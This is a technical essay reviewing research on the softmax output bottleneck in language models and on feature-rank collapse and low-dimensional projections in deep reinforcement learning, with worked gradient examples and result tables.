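This model can't give A and C a probability of 49% each and B and D 1% each. Moving the points changes the equation, but any four points in a plane satisfy one of this kind. With d = 3, the tokens can be at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the model can produce any distribution that gives every token a nonzero probability.

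The limit is less severe than the example suggests. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for a vocabulary of any size. If the tokens lie on a circle and h points at one of them, that token has the highest score, and lengthening h raises its probability from 1/V towards 1. Basri and Jacobs (2026) extended the result to distributions over several of the most likely tokens. The bottleneck therefore mainly restricts how a model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

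Early evidence that the softmax bottleneck hurts real models came from small language models. The output vectors of language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone, and in 2024 Godey and two colleagues found that this crowding can begin at the same time as a drop in performance. They linked both to the bottleneck. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that a wider output layer would have prevented the drop.

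### Scores over whole continuations

Premise 3 concerns how high a rank the task requires. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) measured a related quantity, the rank of the scores that trained models produce over longer stretches of text. Each row of their matrix represents a history (the beginning of a text) and holds the model's next-token scores after that history is followed by each of many possible continuations. The output layer limits the rank of the scores for a single next token, but it doesn't impose the same limit on this matrix, because the continuation can change how the model uses the history.

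The matrices were nonetheless close to low rank. Their singular values followed a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The error of a rank-r approximation depends on the sum of the squared singular values after the r-th. If α is greater than 1/2, this sum stays finite however large the matrix becomes, so a fixed rank can achieve any chosen accuracy. If α is less than 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. For OLMo-7B, an open model, α was about 0.54. For a smaller OLMo model before training, it was about 0.37, so training created the structure.

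Golowich and colleagues also used this structure to generate text. They approximated the row for one prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for nonsensical, unrelated prompts, then continued the original prompt by querying the model only on the nonsensical ones. The continuation's total KL divergence from the model's own predictions was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for an earlier training checkpoint of the same model.

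The rank is low only in a relative sense, however, because 0.54 is just above the threshold. If this power law held exactly in an infinite matrix, the 1,000 leading directions would account for only about 42% of the sum of squared singular values. The measurements also describe the models rather than the language. A model that failed to learn some high-rank structure in text would also appear to have low rank, so we can't determine from these measurements whether text requires more dimensions than the output layer has.

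### The claim that the output layer harms training

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer harms performance mainly during training. The network adjusts its weights by passing a gradient backwards from the scores. For each token's score, the gradient is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if it was the correct token.

In the square example, the activation h = (0.69, 0) gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If A is correct, the gradient is

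g = (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)

The rest of the network receives only Wᵀg, which has two numbers instead of four. We can split g into a part that affects Wᵀg and a part that disappears:

g = (−0.35, 0.15, 0.35, −0.15) + (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25)

Wᵀ maps the second vector to zero. Training moves against the gradient, so that vector would raise the scores of A and C and lower those of B and D, which is the change that this W can't produce.

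Godey and Artzi measured the lost part of the gradient in five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that it had 95 to 99% of the full gradient's length. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. The surviving part therefore has 14 to 31% of the full length, not the 1 to 5% given in Murugan's summary. This matches the cosine similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the surviving part and the full gradient.

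They also prove that the gradients from a large batch of text have a rank close to V, while one training step can change the scores by a matrix of rank at most 2d. Changing the activations contributes up to d dimensions, and changing W contributes up to d more. More elaborate output layers, such as mixtures of softmaxes, can raise the rank of the predictions, but the gradient for each activation still has at most d dimensions.

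#### Two training experiments

To find out whether this matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight language models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. Each had six layers of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They replaced W with a product of two narrower matrices, which limited its rank to a different value in each model, from 32 to 4,096. Each doubling of the rank lowered the loss. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training data. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points, although this compares only one run at each rank.

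In the other experiment, the models had to learn an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer with two output dimensions could solve this task in principle. But models with 576 dimensions learned it less well as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, and with the largest vocabulary they failed at every learning rate tried. Godey and Artzi conclude that the bottleneck can make even trivial patterns impossible to learn.

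### Restricting only the backward pass

In the 2-billion-parameter experiment, lowering the output layer's rank both confined the gradient it sent back to fewer dimensions and restricted which predictions the model could make. Murugan separated these effects in August 2026 with a model that computes its scores with the full W and updates W in the usual way. Only the gradient for the rest of the network passes through a lower-rank approximation of W.

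He trained two small models on Wikipedia text, with five random seeds for each condition. One predicted single bytes and had a width of 32. The other had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a width of 96 and 2.26 million parameters. Without any restriction, the validation loss was 2.25 for the byte model and 5.97 for the larger one. The table shows how much each restriction raised it.

| Model | Rank kept | Only the gradient restricted | Whole output layer restricted |
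|---|---|---|---|
| Byte model | 16 of 32 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| Byte model | 8 of 32 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| Byte model | 4 of 32 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| Larger model | 48 of 96 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

Restricting the whole layer always did more harm, so we can't tell from Godey and Artzi's experiment how much of the damage came from the gradient. But the gradient's share is not negligible, and if the two effects are additive, it is between a third and two thirds. The estimate for the larger model is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.101 that includes zero without the seed Murugan used to choose the learning rates.

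#### Why this doesn't settle the original claim

Murugan removed some of the d directions that normally get through, so the harm he found is not evidence for or against Godey and Artzi's claim about the other V − d directions.

There is also reason to doubt that the rest of the network could use them. For a given W, Wᵀg fully determines how a small change in h would affect the loss. In the square example, no change in h can raise A and C while lowering B and D, so a signal to do this could help the earlier layers only indirectly, for instance by preparing the activations for the value of W later in training.

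Training also does not discard the lost part, because W itself receives the full gradient. In the example, the lost part moves the four corners of the square, which changes the distributions the model can produce. When Murugan removed this part from the updates to W in the byte model, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any condition in the table.

He also disputes the SpamLang result. A sequence that repeats one symbol 64 times gives the model 64 predictions to learn from but only one independent example. He calculates that in the largest SpamLang setting, the model saw each symbol in about five sequences. To test whether the number of sequences matters, he trained a simple model to map each symbol to another. With 128 training predictions per symbol, accuracy was 100% when they came from 128 separate sequences and 27% when they came from two. Too few independent examples could therefore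 explain the SpamLang failure without any gradient bottleneck.

Another of his tests is less convincing. He added up to 3,840 output tokens that were never correct, and the loss stayed the same. But a model can quickly learn to give such tokens almost no probability, after which they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A real vocabulary of that size would be harder to learn.

Murugan's experiments were too small to settle the dispute. Godey and Artzi's models had nearly 900 times as many parameters as his larger model and trained on about 9,000 times as much text. The gradient's share of the damage could grow or shrink over a long training run. But Murugan's model had 85 vocabulary tokens per dimension, compared with 12 in Godey and Artzi's widest model, so even its unrestricted output layer was a more severe bottleneck by this measure.

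### A second path for the gradient

Testing premise 4 requires giving the network more gradient. Murugan tried several extra routes for gradient from the scores to earlier layers, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi had tried three remedies, including a penalty that kept W close to orthogonal, and all three slowed training.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) was a later and more successful attempt. It added a small second output layer that predicts the next token by choosing an earlier position in the text and copying its token. The model learns how much weight to give each output. Because the copying layer chooses among positions in the context rather than the whole vocabulary, a much larger share of its gradient passes through, up to 85% early in a text. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters reached the final loss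 of ordinary models 1.25 times as fast with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens.

The copying layer also gives the model a new way to make predictions, so the gain alone doesn't show that the gradient matters. But most of the gain disappeared when the researchers stopped the copying layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the network. Byte-level models, whose vocabulary is smaller than their width and so creates no bottleneck, didn't benefit from the copying layer at all.

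Both results fit the gradient explanation, but they also fit others. Without the gradient, the network can't learn to produce activations that are useful for copying, so the copying layer would work badly whether or not the main output layer was a bottleneck. Byte-level models have no forward bottleneck either, so that test can't show whether the bottleneck limits the model's predictions or its training. The copying layer also worked about as well when it compared positions using 64 dimensions as when it used 2,048, which counts against the gradient explanation because fewer dimensions should let less of the gradient through.

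The new models also solved SpamLang with vocabularies of up to 512,000 symbols, where ordinary models reached only 34% accuracy. This doesn't answer Murugan's objection. A model that can copy from the context doesn't have to learn each symbol separately, so it would also succeed if the original problem was a lack of examples.

### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Many agents train a value network, which estimates the total future reward for each possible action in a given state. The last hidden layer computes a vector of features, and the output is a weighted sum of them. In most of these methods the network learns partly from its own estimates. Its target for an action is

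target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards, and the estimate comes from an earlier copy of the network. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that feature rank collapses during value-based deep reinforcement learning. They measured effective rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of the singular values. In agents that learned Atari games from recorded play, effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100 out of 512, and their scores generally fell with it. Training longer on the same data lowered both further.

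Their explanation is that gradient descent slightly favours the strongest directions and that bootstrapping repeats this in every round. In a simplified model, a direction's strength after k rounds is 1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1), where s is between 0 and 1. Two directions with s = 0.9 and s = 0.5 both have strength 1 after one round. After two rounds their strengths are 1.9 and 1.5, and they approach 10 and 2 as k grows. The weaker direction therefore contributes less and less to the effective rank.

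Experiments supported a role for bootstrapping. The rank still collapsed when the researchers restarted the network from scratch in every round, but not when they trained it on the actual rewards that followed each action. In a small grid world where they could compute the correct values exactly, they also tried to reproduce those values with a weighted sum of the features, and the error grew as the rank fell. This is evidence for premise 3, because the features no longer provided what the task required.

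Kumar and colleagues tested premise 4 by adding a penalty that keeps the largest and smallest singular values closer together, which usually raises the rank. In the table, CQL is a method designed for recorded data, and Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, the standard method for Atari.

| Training data | Method | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded play | DQN | +74.5% |
| Recorded play | CQL | +14.1% |
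| New play during training | Rainbow | +20.6% |
| New play during training | DQN | −11.5% |

The penalty usually helped, but it also shrinks the largest singular value, so the gains could come from smaller features rather than more dimensions. Kumar and colleagues themselves describe the penalty as treating a symptom.

Gulcehre and colleagues questioned the link between rank and performance in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022). They examined both on three collections of recorded tasks, including Atari, and found that several other factors could confound the link. For example, an unsuitable learning rate might lower the rank and separately harm the agent, so restoring the rank wouldn't undo the harm. They also concluded that bootstrapping alone doesn't explain the collapse in rank.

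### Forcing features through a fixed projection

The best way to avoid such confounding is to set the width directly. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, inserted a fixed matrix B with k perpendicular columns of length one between the features z and the parts of the network that compute values and actions. These parts receive only

h = Bᵀz

which has k numbers. The researchers chose B at random before training and never changed it. This doesn't condemn the agent to a random set of features, because the layers before B can learn to put whatever matters into the directions that B passes on.

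According to the theorem, the network can still produce the correct values after the projection if those values are a linear function of some learnable features and k is at least the rank r of that function. This rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so very few dimensions are enough in tasks with few actions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution, so the experiments matter more.

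In experiments with ten seeds per setting, performance recovered once k passed a task-dependent threshold, and dimensions beyond it made no measurable difference. In simple control problems, such as swinging up a jointed pendulum, agents matched the unrestricted ones with k = 2 but did clearly worse or failed with k = 1. Simplified Atari games needed one to three dimensions. In five full Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, the thresholds were higher but small compared with layers of 512 and 256 features.

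On ten robot-arm tasks learned together, an agent with k = 24 did slightly better than the unrestricted one. Todorov and Sabatelli think the restriction may reduce interference between tasks. They used the learning settings that worked best for the unrestricted agents, so the comparison didn't favour the projection.

This closely approximates the test that premise 4 requires, because k changes while the encoder and the learning method stay the same. Everything the agent uses passes through the projection at every k, but the projection is a limiting bottleneck only when k is below the threshold. On Humanoid, a task in which a simulated body learns to walk, agents with k = 8 performed similarly across a wide range of widths for the encoder layer before the projection.

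The threshold need not equal the rank of the correct values, however. The layers after the projection are nonlinear and can compute many functions from a few numbers, and some extra dimensions may make training easier without being needed for the solution. The scale of the features also affects performance. When the researchers replaced B on Humanoid with a random matrix whose columns were neither perpendicular nor of length one, the features grew rapidly and performance fell, even though k was still 8.

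The study also helps explain why rank and performance seemed closely linked. Unrestricted agents learned well even though their features had a low effective rank. But when the researchers let training change B in one Atari game, the agent collapsed at larger values of k, and the effective rank of its features dropped at the same time. A falling rank can therefore accompany a failure even if a low rank is harmless in itself.

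An agent may still need more dimensions while learning than its final solution requires. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* argues that features which use all their dimensions evenly are better at tracking targets that move during training. This is compatible with small projections, because Todorov and Sabatelli found that agents with a fixed B used nearly all of their k dimensions.

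Adding width helps until the width reaches the rank that the task requires, as in the earlier linear example. The agents reached that point after a few dimensions. Godey and Artzi's language models were still improving as the rank reached 4,096, but they had trained on only 11 billion tokens. That early in training, a higher rank may only speed up learning, and the narrower models might catch up with longer training.
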